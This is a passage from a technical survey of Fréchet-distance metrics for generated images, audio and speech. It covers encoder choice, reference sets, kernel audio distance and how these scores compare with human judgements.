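| Parti-Prompts | 4 | the image people preferred for each prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| COCO | 9 | real photographs | 41.7% | 36.1% | 66.7% |

FID and FD-DINOv2 tie on HPDv2 because they rank all ten sources in the same order. Their agreement with people is partly built in, because the reference set consists of the images people preferred. A model that people often prefer supplies many of the reference images and is then compared with its own images. This also explains why both metrics ranked the real COCO photographs, one of the ten sources, seventh when people ranked them second. Five of the six pairs that the metrics ordered differently from people involve these photographs. Parti-Prompts has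 the same design and only four models, so it cannot separate the metrics either.

The COCO benchmark avoids this problem by using real photographs as the reference, but both metrics were worse than random guessing when predicting which of two models people ranked higher. FD-DINOv2's listed scores put only 10 of the 36 pairs in the right order, which is 28%, not the reported 36%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best score on both metrics but came seventh of nine in the human ranking. FLUX.1 [dev], which people ranked first, came fifth by FID and seventh by FD-DINOv2.

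This comparison is a reason not to use either score to predict which modern text-to-image model people will like, but it is not a clean test of realism. The human ranking came from a public leaderboard, where people vote on other images and can favor pictures that are attractive or follow the prompt closely. A polished illustration may win such a vote and still be very unlike an everyday COCO photograph. The FD-DINOv2 values, between 6.6 and 8.1, are also unexpectedly low for models that generated images for only 1,000 prompts. Stein and colleagues measured 21 for real ImageNet photographs with 50,000 images, and smaller samples should raise the score, so Koo and colleagues probably scaled the features or the distance differently.

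cFreD did better on COCO, which suggests that taking the prompt into account helps. But Koo and colleagues tried every combination of 43 image encoders and 43 text encoders to select the pair it uses. The comparison therefore favours cFreD for the same reason that Stein and colleagues' comparison favours DINOv2.

### Generators that learn from DINOv2

Since 2024, many developers have used DINOv2 to help train image generators that others then score using DINOv2 features. The best-known method is REPA (representation alignment). It trains a diffusion model to remove noise from images and also to make the features in one of its middle layers, after they pass through a small extra network, resemble the features that DINOv2 computes from the clean image. This speeds up training and usually improves the results.

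Such a generator could get a good FD-DINOv2 by reproducing whatever DINOv2 responds to, without its images looking correspondingly better to people. Projected GAN shows that this can happen with ImageNet features and FID. But REPA's link to the score is less direct, because it compares only internal features and never passes a generated image through DINOv2. REPA also normally uses a smaller DINOv2 network than FD-DINOv2 does, although Stein and colleagues found that the two sizes produce highly correlated scores.

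Self-Flow, a method from Chefer and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it needs no outside encoder. It adds different amounts of noise to different patches of a training image. The generator learns to remove the noise and to predict the features that a copy of itself, with weights averaged over training, computes from a cleaner version of the image. This setup resembles DINOv2's student and teacher but uses none of DINOv2's weights.

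The comparison covers text-to-image models of about 625 million parameters, trained with five methods. SRA aligns a model with its own features. The SigLIP 2 version of REPA replaces DINOv2 with an encoder trained on images and text. The percentages show the improvement over ordinary training.

| Training method | Outside encoder | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 4.08 | 204.49 |
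| SigLIP 2 alignment | SigLIP 2 | 3.97 (3%) | 196.75 (4%) |
| REPA | DINOv2 | 3.92 (4%) | 173.35 (15%) |
| SRA | none | 3.70 (9%) | 176.79 (14%) |
| Self-Flow | none | 3.61 (12%) | 167.98 (18%) |

Self-Flow had the best FD-DINOv2, even though REPA was trained with DINOv2 features. So a generator can do well on this metric without using DINOv2, and any advantage REPA gained from those features was too small to put it first.

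The other rows do suggest some bias. For SigLIP 2, SRA and Self-Flow, the percentage improvement in FD-DINOv2 was about one and a half times the improvement in FID, but for REPA it was nearly four times. REPA also beat SRA on FD-DINOv2 but lost to it on FID. We would expect this if alignment with DINOv2 improved the FD-DINOv2 score more than it improved the images.

REPA's lead over SRA on FD-DINOv2 may come from the shared encoder, or DINOv2 may have taught REPA's generator something that people would notice and Inception misses. A real-or-fake test of images from REPA and SRA could distinguish the two explanations. If people found SRA's images at least as realistic and the two sets were equally varied, REPA's lead would be an effect of the shared encoder. Until someone runs such a test, a small lead on FD-DINOv2 is weak evidence that a generator that learned from DINOv2 is better, and a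 Fréchet distance computed with an unrelated encoder is a sensible check.

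## Fréchet audio distance and the choice of audio features

The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) applies the same formula as FID to sound. Its original encoder was VGGish, a sound classifier. On one collection of everyday sounds, FAD with VGGish had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings, while FAD with a newer sound classifier had a correlation above 0.5. Researchers now compute FAD with many different encoders, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a FAD value.

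### A metric for restored recordings

In *Fréchet Audio Distance*, Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) designed FAD for music enhancement, the task of removing noise from a poor recording and making it sound more like a studio one. The usual measure, the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), compares each output with a clean original of the same performance, which often doesn't exist. SDR can also penalise small changes heavily. Music played about 5% faster got the lowest SDR in their listening test, −21, though listeners considered this one of the milder distortions. FAD needs no matching original, because it compares the outputs as a set with a large collection of clean music.

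VGGish, an adaptation of an image-recognition network, was trained to sort YouTube videos into more than 3,000 classes by their sound. Its input is a spectrogram of about one second of audio, a grid of loudness values for 64 frequency bands at 96 successive moments. The feature vector is the 128 numbers from the layer before the classification. Kilgour and colleagues extracted one vector from a one-second window every half second, so a five-second clip contributes nine points to the cloud.

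The reference set was 540 hours of music from the Magnatagatune dataset, sampled at 16 kHz, and the test set was another 60 hours. The test music was distorted with noise, clicks, echoes, filters that remove high or low frequencies, and changes in pitch and speed. FAD was 0.2 for the undistorted music and generally rose with the strength of each distortion.

Twenty people then compared pairs of versions of the same five-second clip and chose the one that sounded more like a studio recording. They made 69,300 comparisons across 300 clips, each of which had a clean original and 21 distorted versions. Kilgour and colleagues converted the choices into a quality score for each kind of distortion. FAD's correlation with these scores was 0.52 (counting agreement as positive), compared with 0.39 for SDR and −0.15 and −0.01 for two simpler signal comparisons.

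With only 21 data points, the lead over SDR could easily be due to chance. Filters caused the most noticeable disagreements. Removing frequencies below 500 Hz gave a FAD of 2.34, while speeding the music up so that it lasted 80% of its original length gave only 0.82. Yet listeners scored the faster music much lower (−3.60) than the filtered music (−1.12). Without the four filtered versions, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.70.

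This was stronger evidence than Heusel and colleagues' test of FID on damaged photographs, which had no human ratings. But it also used only damaged versions of real recordings. None of the 21 distortions imitates other mistakes a generator can make, such as a melody that wanders or a bark that doesn't sound like a dog's. Kilgour and colleagues suspected that FAD would also be useful for generated audio but left the question to later work. Developers of audio generators widely adopted FAD, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) calls it the default automatic metric of the period.

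### What the encoders leave out

An encoder's input format removes some information before the network runs. A digital recording can contain frequencies only up to half its sample rate, so VGGish, which takes audio at 16 kHz, receives nothing above 8 kHz, although people can hear up to about 20 kHz. If two generators differ only above 8 kHz, they get the same FAD with VGGish, even if one sounds bright and the other muffled.

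The table gives the limits of some common encoders, based on *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) and *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024). CLAP is the audio counterpart of the image network CLIP, and Microsoft and the research group LAION have each trained versions of it.

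| Encoder | Training task | Highest frequency | Audio per feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | classify videos by their sound | 8 kHz | 1 s |
| PANNs (WGM-LogMel version) | classify sounds | 16 kHz | up to 10 s |
| CLAP (Microsoft) | match sounds with captions | 22 kHz | up to 7 s |
| CLAP (LAION) | match sounds with captions | 24 kHz | up to 10 s |
| MERT | reproduce other models' features of music | 12 kHz | up to 5 s |
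| EnCodec (48 kHz version) | compress and rebuild audio | 24 kHz | 1 s |

Most encoders also take only one channel, so the software has to mix left and right first. Of the encoders that Gui and colleagues compared, only two audio codecs, DAC and the 48 kHz version of EnCodec, accepted stereo. With the others, FAD cannot detect when an instrument is on the wrong side.

FAD misses long-range structure for a different reason. The mean and covariance of a set of windows do not depend on the order of the windows. If someone cut every generated song into one-second pieces and shuffled them, FAD with VGGish would change only because of the windows that straddle the cuts. Kilgour and colleagues called this a key disadvantage of their method. An encoder with a ten-second window reduces the problem but still cannot capture whether a chorus returns after a minute.

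The training task removes further information. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, Jeong (2026) altered recordings of speech and everyday sounds and measured the FAD between the clean and altered versions with six encoders. To put the results on one scale, Jeong divided each log(1 + FAD) by the largest such value for the same encoder across all alterations.

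Whisper, a speech recogniser, averaged 0.15 for noise, filtering and reverberation but 0.50 for reversing the audio or shuffling pieces of it. This fits its training, which rewards correct transcription in noisy conditions. EnCodec had the opposite pattern, averaging 0.45 for the first group and 0.04 for the second. A codec has to preserve fine detail to rebuild the sound, but Jeong averaged its features over each clip, which discards their order. VGGish responded most to large changes of pitch and timbre. It also reacted to a shift of one semitone, which listeners would usually accept as natural variation, scoring 0.36 to Whisper's 0.04.

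These scores are better for comparing alterations within one encoder than for comparing encoders, because the 1 inside the logarithm makes them depend on the scale of the features. CLAP's largest FAD was about 1 and EnCodec's about 149, so an alteration that produces a tenth of the encoder's maximum FAD scores 0.14 with CLAP and 0.55 with EnCodec. Jeong had no listener ratings, so the experiment shows which alterations change the score but not whether they matter to people.

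### Everyday sounds

Tailleur and colleagues tested eight encoders against listeners' ratings from the 2023 DCASE challenge, a competition in sound analysis and generation. Nine systems generated short sounds in seven categories: dog barks, footsteps, gunshots, keyboards, vehicles, rain, and sneezes or coughs. The 91 listeners rated 20 sounds from each system in each category for audio quality and for fit to the category. This gave 63 average ratings for quality and 63 for fit to compare with 63 FADs.

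FAD computed with the WGM-LogMel version of PANNs had a Spearman correlation above 0.5 with both ratings. Microsoft's CLAP came second. The correlations were below 0.1 for VGGish and also very weak for MERT, which was trained on music. The number of features does not explain the difference, because reducing every encoder to 128 features lowered the correlations by only about 0.01.

VGGish was trained on about 350,000 hours of audio and PANNs on about 5,000, so more training data did not help here. The difference in labels is a more likely explanation. VGGish's labels describe whole videos, and a video labelled "dog" may contain no barking, whereas people labelled the PANNs training clips by their sound. But PANNs also receives higher frequencies and longer windows, and the experiment did not separate these possible causes.

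The result may exaggerate VGGish's weakness. Eight of the nine systems were selected because they had the best FADs in the competition, and the ninth was the organisers' baseline. If the organisers computed FAD with VGGish, as was usual at the time, this selection narrowed the range of VGGish scores, which tends to weaken their correlation with the ratings. The encoders' performance also varied by category. VGGish did well on gunshots and sneezes but extremely poorly on the rest, although Tailleur and colleagues warn that each category has only nine data points.

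Some researchers have since changed encoders. *SsgCaps* (2026), a dataset for evaluating generated sound scenes, recommends PANNs over VGGish because it agrees better with listeners.

### Kernel audio distance

Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025), in *KAD*, propose replacing the Fréchet formula with the kernel audio distance (KAD), which is 100 times the unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, computed with a Gaussian kernel. They set the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs of feature vectors in the reference set, so changing the reference set changes the kernel. Two vectors at that distance have a similarity of 0.61, which keeps the kernel from being so wide that it compares little more than the means.

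In the earlier example, where the real feature follows N(0, 1) and the generated feature is always −1 or +1, the FD is 0 but KAD detects the difference. The median distance between real values is 0.95, and the average similarity is 0.559 within the real set, 0.556 within the generated set and 0.531 between them. KAD is therefore 100 × (0.559 + 0.556 − 2 × 0.531), or about 5.2.

Chung and colleagues used the same DCASE ratings but averaged them into one value for each of the nine systems. The strongest Spearman correlations, ignoring sign, were 0.93 for KAD and 0.80 for FAD. This difference is small for nine systems, because placing one system four ranks too high, with the others in order, lowers a perfect correlation to 0.83. The averaging explains why FAD can reach 0.80 here when Tailleur and colleagues' best figures were only somewhat above 0.5.

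KAD has a clearer advantage when there are few clips. Chung and colleagues increased the number of generated clips from 100 to 3,839. FAD's upward bias roughly halved each time the number of clips doubled, while KAD stayed close to its final value. KAD varied more from sample to sample, but this variation was no larger than FAD's bias.

KAD can also be faster than FAD. For 10,000 clips with 2,048 features each, KAD took 0.05 seconds on a graphics card and FAD took 2.2 seconds. The difference matters if a developer computes the distance at every training step, but 2.2 seconds is negligible compared with the time it takes to generate 10,000 clips. With VGGish's 128 features, FAD was faster at that sample size.

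The choice between the formulas can change a ranking. *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports FAD and KAD, both computed from PANNs features, for systems that add sound to silent video. VinTAGe had a better KAD than Frieren (1.08 compared with 1.27) but a worse FAD (17.88 compared with 12.8). The study's listeners compared each system only with the researchers' own, so the results don't show directly whether people would prefer VinTAGe or Frieren.

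### Codec features and compressed audio

In *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, Dolby researchers Biswas and Villemoes (2025) compared both formulas with listeners' ratings and found that the Fréchet formula did better. The ratings came from a MUSHRA test, in which listeners grade several processed versions of an excerpt against the original. The 66 listeners had judged 24 mono excerpts of speech, music and mixtures after compression at low data rates.

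Biswas and Villemoes were mainly interested in neural codecs, networks that compress audio into a compact code and then rebuild the audio from it. They used the features each codec computes just before the final compression step. DACe is their improved version of DAC. They also tested CLAP and OpenL3, a network that learned which sounds and images occur together. The table gives correlations with the ratings, where higher is better. MMD uses essentially the same kernel method as KAD.

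| Encoder | Pearson, FAD | Pearson, MMD | Spearman, FAD | Spearman, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| DAC, 8 kb/s | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DAC, 16 kb/s | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DACe, 24 kb/s | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| CLAP (Microsoft) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CLAP (LAION, sounds) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CLAP (LAION, music) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
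| OpenL3 (music, 128 bands) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| OpenL3 (music, 256 bands) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

FAD had the higher correlation for most encoders, though not for EnCodec. For the last encoder in the table, the order also reversed when Biswas and Villemoes excluded versions altered only by removing high frequencies. They suggest that FAD is steadier because it estimates only means and covariances, whereas the kernel method also responds to finer differences that may be noise.

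This does not overturn the KAD result, because the task was different. Biswas and Villemoes compared windows of one compressed excerpt with windows of the original, so each set of embeddings came from a single excerpt. A generated clip has no original, and its faults are not necessarily those of compression. Biswas and Villemoes present their test as a minimum requirement, arguing that features that fail to reflect human judgement on compressed audio are unlikely to work for generated audio.

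In both studies, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of formula. Changing the formula changed the Pearson correlations in the table by at most 0.11, while changing the encoder changed FAD's correlation from 0.38 to 0.85.

Biswas and Villemoes also conclude that better codecs have better features, since listeners preferred DACe to DAC and DAC to EnCodec. But this version of EnCodec was trained only on music, while two thirds of the excerpts contained speech. That mismatch could explain EnCodec's poor result just as well, and the gain from DAC to DACe is small.

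### Music and the quality of the reference set

Gui and colleagues examined FAD for generated music and found problems with both the encoder and the reference set. Many papers used MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second YouTube excerpts with expert captions, as the reference set. Gui and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract recording-quality labels from the captions. It labelled 39% of excerpts low quality and 1% high quality, while 58% of captions did not mention recording quality. A generator that produces clean recordings could therefore get a worse FAD than one that imitates the noise in MusicCaps.

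Gui and colleagues proposed two replacement reference sets: FMA-Pop, with 4,230 popular songs from many genres, and MusCC, with 289 professionally mixed songs. To see which music scored well against each reference set, they computed a separate FAD for every MusicCaps excerpt, using its windows as the generated set. With a LAION version of CLAP and MusCC as the reference, the five excerpts with the lowest FADs were all pop or rock. With FMA-Pop as the reference, the lowest five included jazz and Latin music. With VGGish and MusicCaps, four of the five excerpts with the highest FADs were bagpipe music. They acknowledge that five excerpts are only anecdotal evidence, but a high FAD can evidently indicate an unusual instrument as well as a poor recording.

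Per-song FAD also penalises songs that vary little. If all the windows of a song have identical features, its covariance is zero and the formula becomes |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr), which includes the full variance of the reference set. This may be partly why the highest FADs computed with MERT features were for synthetic tones that hardly changed.

Gui and colleagues had ten Microsoft participants rate 300 excerpts for acoustic quality (the absence of noise and artefacts) and musical quality (composition and performance). The excerpts comprised 100 songs from FMA-Pop, 50 excerpts from MusicCaps, and 50 from each of the generators Mubert, MusicLM and MusicGen. Per-song FAD agreed best with both ratings when computed with CLAP. With an early layer of MERT, it agreed better with the musical ratings than with the acoustic ones, and with VGGish it agreed poorly with both. Using MusCC instead of MusicCaps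 as the reference improved the prediction of musical quality, especially with CLAP, but had no clear effect for acoustic quality.

Gui and colleagues computed these correlations separately within each source, so the test supports using per-song FAD to find bad clips but doesn't show that FAD can rank generators. They also adapted Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation method to audio, because FAD's sample-size bias differed between generators and between encoders.

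In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking of generators directly. They collected 2,520 comparisons of clips from seven text-to-music systems, 120 for each pair of systems. Listeners heard two clips generated from the same prompt, which they did not see, and chose which was better in fidelity and which in musicality. The table ranks the systems from 1 (best) to 7.

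| System | Listeners | FAD, VGGish | FAD, CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, large | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| MusicGen, medium | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen, small | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AudioLDM2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion v1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FAD put 12 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as listeners did, whether it used VGGish or CLAP. That gives a Kendall correlation of 0.14, which is the share of pairs in the listeners' order minus the share in the opposite order. CLAP had been among the best encoders for judging single songs, but it was no better than VGGish for ranking these systems.

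Huang and colleagues propose a replacement, MAD, which uses MERT features and a comparison method called MAUVE. MAUVE sorts the feature vectors into clusters and compares how the real and generated sets are distributed among them. MAD ordered 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, a correlation of 0.62, and all four mistakes involved Stable Audio Open. Huang and colleagues call this correlation statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

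They chose MAD's design using artificially degraded music and then tested it on the listeners' choices, which makes the comparison fairer than selecting a metric on the same human data. In one test, they changed the timing and pitch of notes in digital scores before turning them into audio, which made the music worse but kept the sound clean. With VGGish features, the measured distances changed almost randomly as the damage increased. Averaged over encoders, using the best layer of each, MAUVE ordered the levels of damage better than the Fréchet formula did (0.73 compared with 0.44). In another test, they made MusicGen's output less coherent by limiting how much of the preceding music it could use. The Fréchet formula ordered those levels better than MAUVE did (0.92 compared with 0.81).

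*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons of 6,000 songs from 12 models. According to *MuQ-Eval* (2026), every metric in that test misranked at least one system. *MuQ-Eval* proposes predicting the quality of each clip separately, which metrics that compare whole sets of clips cannot do.

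### Speech

For speech, a Fréchet distance does not measure whether each clip contains the right words, just as FID does not measure whether each image fits its prompt. Swapping the recordings of different sentences would leave FAD exactly the same, and swapping the speakers' voices could leave it almost the same. *A Survey of Deep Learning Audio Generation Methods* (2024) also notes that speech with a low FAD may not match the input text.

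In *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation*, Kim, Agarwal and Cerina (2026) compared five speech encoders on four text-to-speech systems. The reference set was 100 hours of audiobook recordings by 251 speakers. They recommend WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech, because its features gave the most stable results. The table compares WavLM's Fréchet distances with the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong and with naturalness ratings from 32 listeners.

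| Source | Voices | Naturalness (1–5) | Word errors | FD, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | many | 4.52 | 9.2% | 0.16 |
| XTTS | many | 4.16 | 10.0% | 1.06 |
| YourTTS | many | 3.75 | 15.7% | 1.90 |
| VITS | one | 4.25 | 11.9% | 2.44 |
| Tacotron2 | one | 3.63 | 13.7% | 2.58 |

YourTTS had a better distance than VITS, although listeners found VITS more natural and the recogniser made fewer errors on it. VITS speaks with a single voice, while the reference set has hundreds, so a metric that measures variety should penalise it. Listeners judging one clip at a time could not notice the lack of other voices. The correlation between distance and naturalness is −0.72 across all five sources, but it weakens to −0.37 without real speech. Four systems are too few for a reliable estimate, but most of the apparent agreement comes from separating real speech from synthetic speech.

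Using features from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network, did not solve the problem. With these features, YourTTS scored better than real recordings from the harder of two test sets. Distances from ECAPA-TDNN and Whisper also did not rise steadily with added noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that Fréchet distances can complement listening tests but not replace them. An evaluator also has to check the words by transcribing each clip, and the speaker by comparing each voice with the one it should match.

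### What a paper must name

The name "FAD" does not identify the encoder. *AudioGAR* (2026) uses "FAD" for distances computed with VGGish and "FD" for those computed with PANNs, while Tran and colleagues call their PANNs distances "FAD". *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* advises readers to ask for the encoder, the reference set and the number of clips before believing a ranking.

The exact version of the encoder also matters, since the LAION versions of CLAP for sounds and for music gave different results in several of these studies. A paper should also name the layer that supplied the features and the sample rate and number of channels at every step. If a generator produces stereo audio at 44.1 kHz and the evaluator converts it to mono at 16 kHz, the score does not measure stereo placement or frequencies above 8 kHz.

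Finally, a paper must state the window length and whether it treats each window as a separate point. Kilgour and colleagues did, whereas Jeong first averaged the features over each clip. If a clip had nine windows with independent features, averaging would divide the covariance by nine. Two papers could therefore report very different FADs even with the same encoder, clips and reference set.

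## Which real data the score is measured against

A Fréchet distance compares generated samples with a reference set of real ones, so the score depends on the reference set. Evaluators usually use the training set, a held-out split or an outside dataset, and the score measures something different in each case.

A score against the training set measures how closely the generated samples match that set's mean and covariance. This is the standard choice for ImageNet, whose training set of about 1.3 million photographs is so large that its statistics have little sampling error. A score against a held-out split, which the generator did not train on, shows whether the samples resemble new data from the same source. But held-out splits are usually much smaller, and a small reference set adds sampling bias of its own.

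An outside dataset is one collected separately from the model's training data. Evaluators of text-to-image models often use COCO photographs as the reference, and *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) compares six reference sets for one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. With an outside reference, the score includes the difference between the two datasets, for example when a music generator trained on clean recordings is scored against noisy MusicCaps excerpts.

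The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking of generators. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in the training data and N(0.5, 1) in an outside dataset. A generator that reproduces the training distribution perfectly has an FD of 0 against the training data and 0.25 against the outside data. A flawed generator whose feature follows N(0.3, 1) has an FD of 0.09 against the training data and 0.04 against the outside data. The flawed generator scores better against the outside data only because its error moves the feature's mean closer to that dataset's mean.

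### Generated images that score better than photographs

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Yang and colleagues list 22 results for generators not trained directly on a Fréchet distance, and 12 of them are lower than 1.68. The lowest is 1.01, for BAR-L.

In a preference test that Yang and colleagues ran with 17 participants, people preferred real validation photographs to images from even the strongest generator. That generator had been trained to lower Fréchet distances, and its FID was 0.77, less than half that of the photographs.

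Sampling bias probably accounts for about 0.85 of the photographs' score of 1.68. The rest may come from small differences between the validation and training photographs.

A generator also has two advantages over the validation photographs. It learned from the training photographs, so it can pick up peculiarities of that collection. Its developers can choose the checkpoint and guidance scale that give the lowest FID against the same reference set.

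People probably disagree with the score mainly because generated images can closely match the mean and covariance of real images' Inception features and still have visible flaws. The validation set has an FID of 1.68 against the training set, so a generator with a lower FID matches the training set's statistics more closely than the validation set does. That isn't evidence that its images look more realistic than photographs.

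### The Fréchet distance ratio

The ratio FDr is a generator's FD divided by the FD of the validation photographs, with both computed in the same encoder. Yang and colleagues average it over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. The table shows five generators.

| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
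| BAR-L | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 | 3.57 |
| REPA-E | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 6.28 | 3.04 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 0.85 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 9.87 | 12.65 | 5.45 |
| Drift-L (pixels) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.33 | 6.51 | 22.13 | 26.49 | 10.51 |
| PixNerd-XL | 1.25 | 1.21 | 3.57 | 3.56 | 9.12 | 11.36 | 5.01 |

SiT-XL/2 with REPA and Drift-L have the same ratio in Inception features, but Drift-L's average is almost twice as high. PixNerd-XL has the worst FID of the five models but a better average than either. In DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP features, all five models' images are much further from the training set than the validation photographs are. This fits people's preference for real photographs better than FID does. But the preference test did not compare the five models with one another, so it can't show whether the average ranks them correctly.

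FD is a squared distance, so an FDr of 2 means that generated images are √2, or about 1.41, times as far from the training set as validation photographs are. Yang and colleagues interpret it as twice the perceptual distance, which overstates the difference. BAR-L's ratio of 3.29 in DINOv2 features corresponds to 1.81 times the distance, and Drift-L's 26.49 in CLIP features to 5.15 times. These distances are between features and may not match the differences people perceive.

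Sampling bias also affects the ratio, pulling it towards 1. The one-step generator pMF-B has an FID of 3.31, and dividing this by 1.68 gives a ratio of about 2. If 0.85 of each score were sampling bias, removing it would leave 2.46 and 0.83, a ratio of almost 3.

The average depends most on the encoders with the largest ratios. SigLIP 2 and CLIP account for 77% of Drift-L's total, so its average gives little information about the other four encoders. The ratios divide by the validation photographs' score, which is very small with some encoders (0.60 with SigLIP 2 and 0.04 with MAE), so a small error in it would noticeably change every generator's ratio. Yang and colleagues say that the average depends on the choice of encoders, still relies on the Gaussian summary and does not replace human evaluation.

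### One model scored against two reference sets

*The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (Bethune, Turrisi et al., 2026) reports scores for its model against both the training data and a named public dataset. The model converts text, images and audio into discrete codes called tokens, and learns to fill in tokens hidden during training. It can then generate an image from a caption or speech from a transcript.

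For images, the second reference set is CC12M, which contains captioned images from the web. For speech, it is LibriSpeech-PC, a collection of audiobook recordings. The table includes the main 3-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones that Bethune and colleagues trained to test a technique called anti-masking.

| Model | FID, training data | FID, CC12M | FD-DINOv2, training data | FD-DINOv2, CC12M | FAD, training data | FAD, LibriSpeech-PC |
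|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10.41 | 10.06 | 112.12 | 107.61 | 0.218 | 0.368 |
| 1.3 billion, ordinary masking | 18.69 | 26.77 | 306.19 | 395.73 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 1.3 billion, anti-masking | 17.81 | 21.04 | 302.61 | 361.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The large model scores slightly better on CC12M than on its training data, whereas both smaller models score clearly worse. Bethune and colleagues list CC12M among their sources of training images, so this comparison can't show that the large model generalises to new images and the smaller ones don't.

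The "training data" reference is a fresh random draw from the training mixture. The main run ended before completing one pass through the mixture, so the draw may include samples the model was never trained on.

LibriSpeech-PC is a better outside test because Bethune and colleagues do not list it as a training source, though the 2 million hours of web audio they trained on could include some of the same audiobooks. FAD is higher on LibriSpeech-PC for all three models.

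Even so, the change of reference set does not explain all of the rise in FAD, because the prompts changed too. The model generated speech from LibriSpeech-PC transcripts for one score and from training transcripts for the other. For the large model, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 12.4% to 16.4%, and an automatic rating of production quality fell from 6.89 to 6.01. Neither measure uses a reference set, so the generated speech itself must have changed, and it was probably worse.

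The same applies to the images, which were generated from captions in whichever dataset supplied the reference. To isolate the effect of the reference set, an evaluator would have to score one fixed set of generated images against both. It would also help to score real images the model had not seen against each reference set, as Yang and colleagues do for ImageNet, to show how much of each score even real data would receive.

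The choice of reference set also changes how large an improvement looks. In anti-masking, each training sample appears twice in a batch, and the tokens hidden in one copy are visible in the other. To keep computation equal, the model with ordinary masking went through the data twice and the anti-masking model once. Anti-masking lowered FID by 5% against the training data (from 18.69 to 17.81) but by 21% against CC12M (from 26.77 to 21.04). It lowered FD-DINOv2 by 1% against the training data and 9% against CC12M, and FAD by about 8% against the training data and 30% against LibriSpeech-PC.

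From the training-data scores alone, anti-masking would seem to make little difference. All three metrics show a larger gain on the second reference set, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one encoder. The speech result is better evidence than the CC12M result that anti-masking helps with unfamiliar data, because CC12M was in the training mixture. But the comparison involves only one pair of multimodal models, and no listeners or viewers judged their output.

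### A swap that changed no ranking

Changing the reference set can also make almost no difference. In *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT*, Mirafzali, Shashi and colleagues (2026) compared four generators of handwritten digits, three of which use equations from theoretical physics. They trained each model three times on MNIST and scored 10,000 generated digits per run against 10,000 training images. The average FIDs were 16.20, 16.93, 17.33 and 27.86.

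They then recomputed FID, KID, precision and recall against MNIST's held-out test images. The values changed by at most a few tenths, and the models stayed in the same order on every metric. The three best FIDs were only 1.13 apart, so uneven changes of a few tenths could have reordered them. Switching to the test images therefore probably shifted the models' scores by similar amounts.

We would expect this result when both reference sets are samples of the same population and are compared with the same kind of generated images. The comparison by Bethune and colleagues met neither condition. MNIST is a very simple dataset and four models are few, so the result doesn't show that replacing a held-out split with the training set is harmless in general. It does suggest that developers who use the training set for convenience will usually get the same ranking as they would with a held-out split,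 provided that none of the models copies its training data.

### Why the score does not penalise copying

If a generator returned every training image exactly once, its outputs would have the same mean and covariance as the training set, so its FID against that set would be 0. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) calls this worst case the copycat, which is useless as a generator despite its perfect score. The ratio FDr has the same weakness because it also uses the training set as its reference.

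A copycat that returns its training images also scores well against held-out test images. When Jiralerspong and colleagues scored one against CIFAR-10's test images using DINOv2 features, it beat the best existing generators. The training and test images come from the same population, so copies of the training images match the test set as well as any other real images would. With 50,000 training images, a copycat that returns all of them gets, on average, the same test score as a perfect generator that produces 50,000 new images.

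A held-out reference can reveal copying when the training set is small, because the copies then lack variety. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and scored against all 60,000. FID fell until the model began to reproduce its training images, then gradually rose. The rise reflects the lost variety, so it would be smaller for a model that copied a much larger training set.

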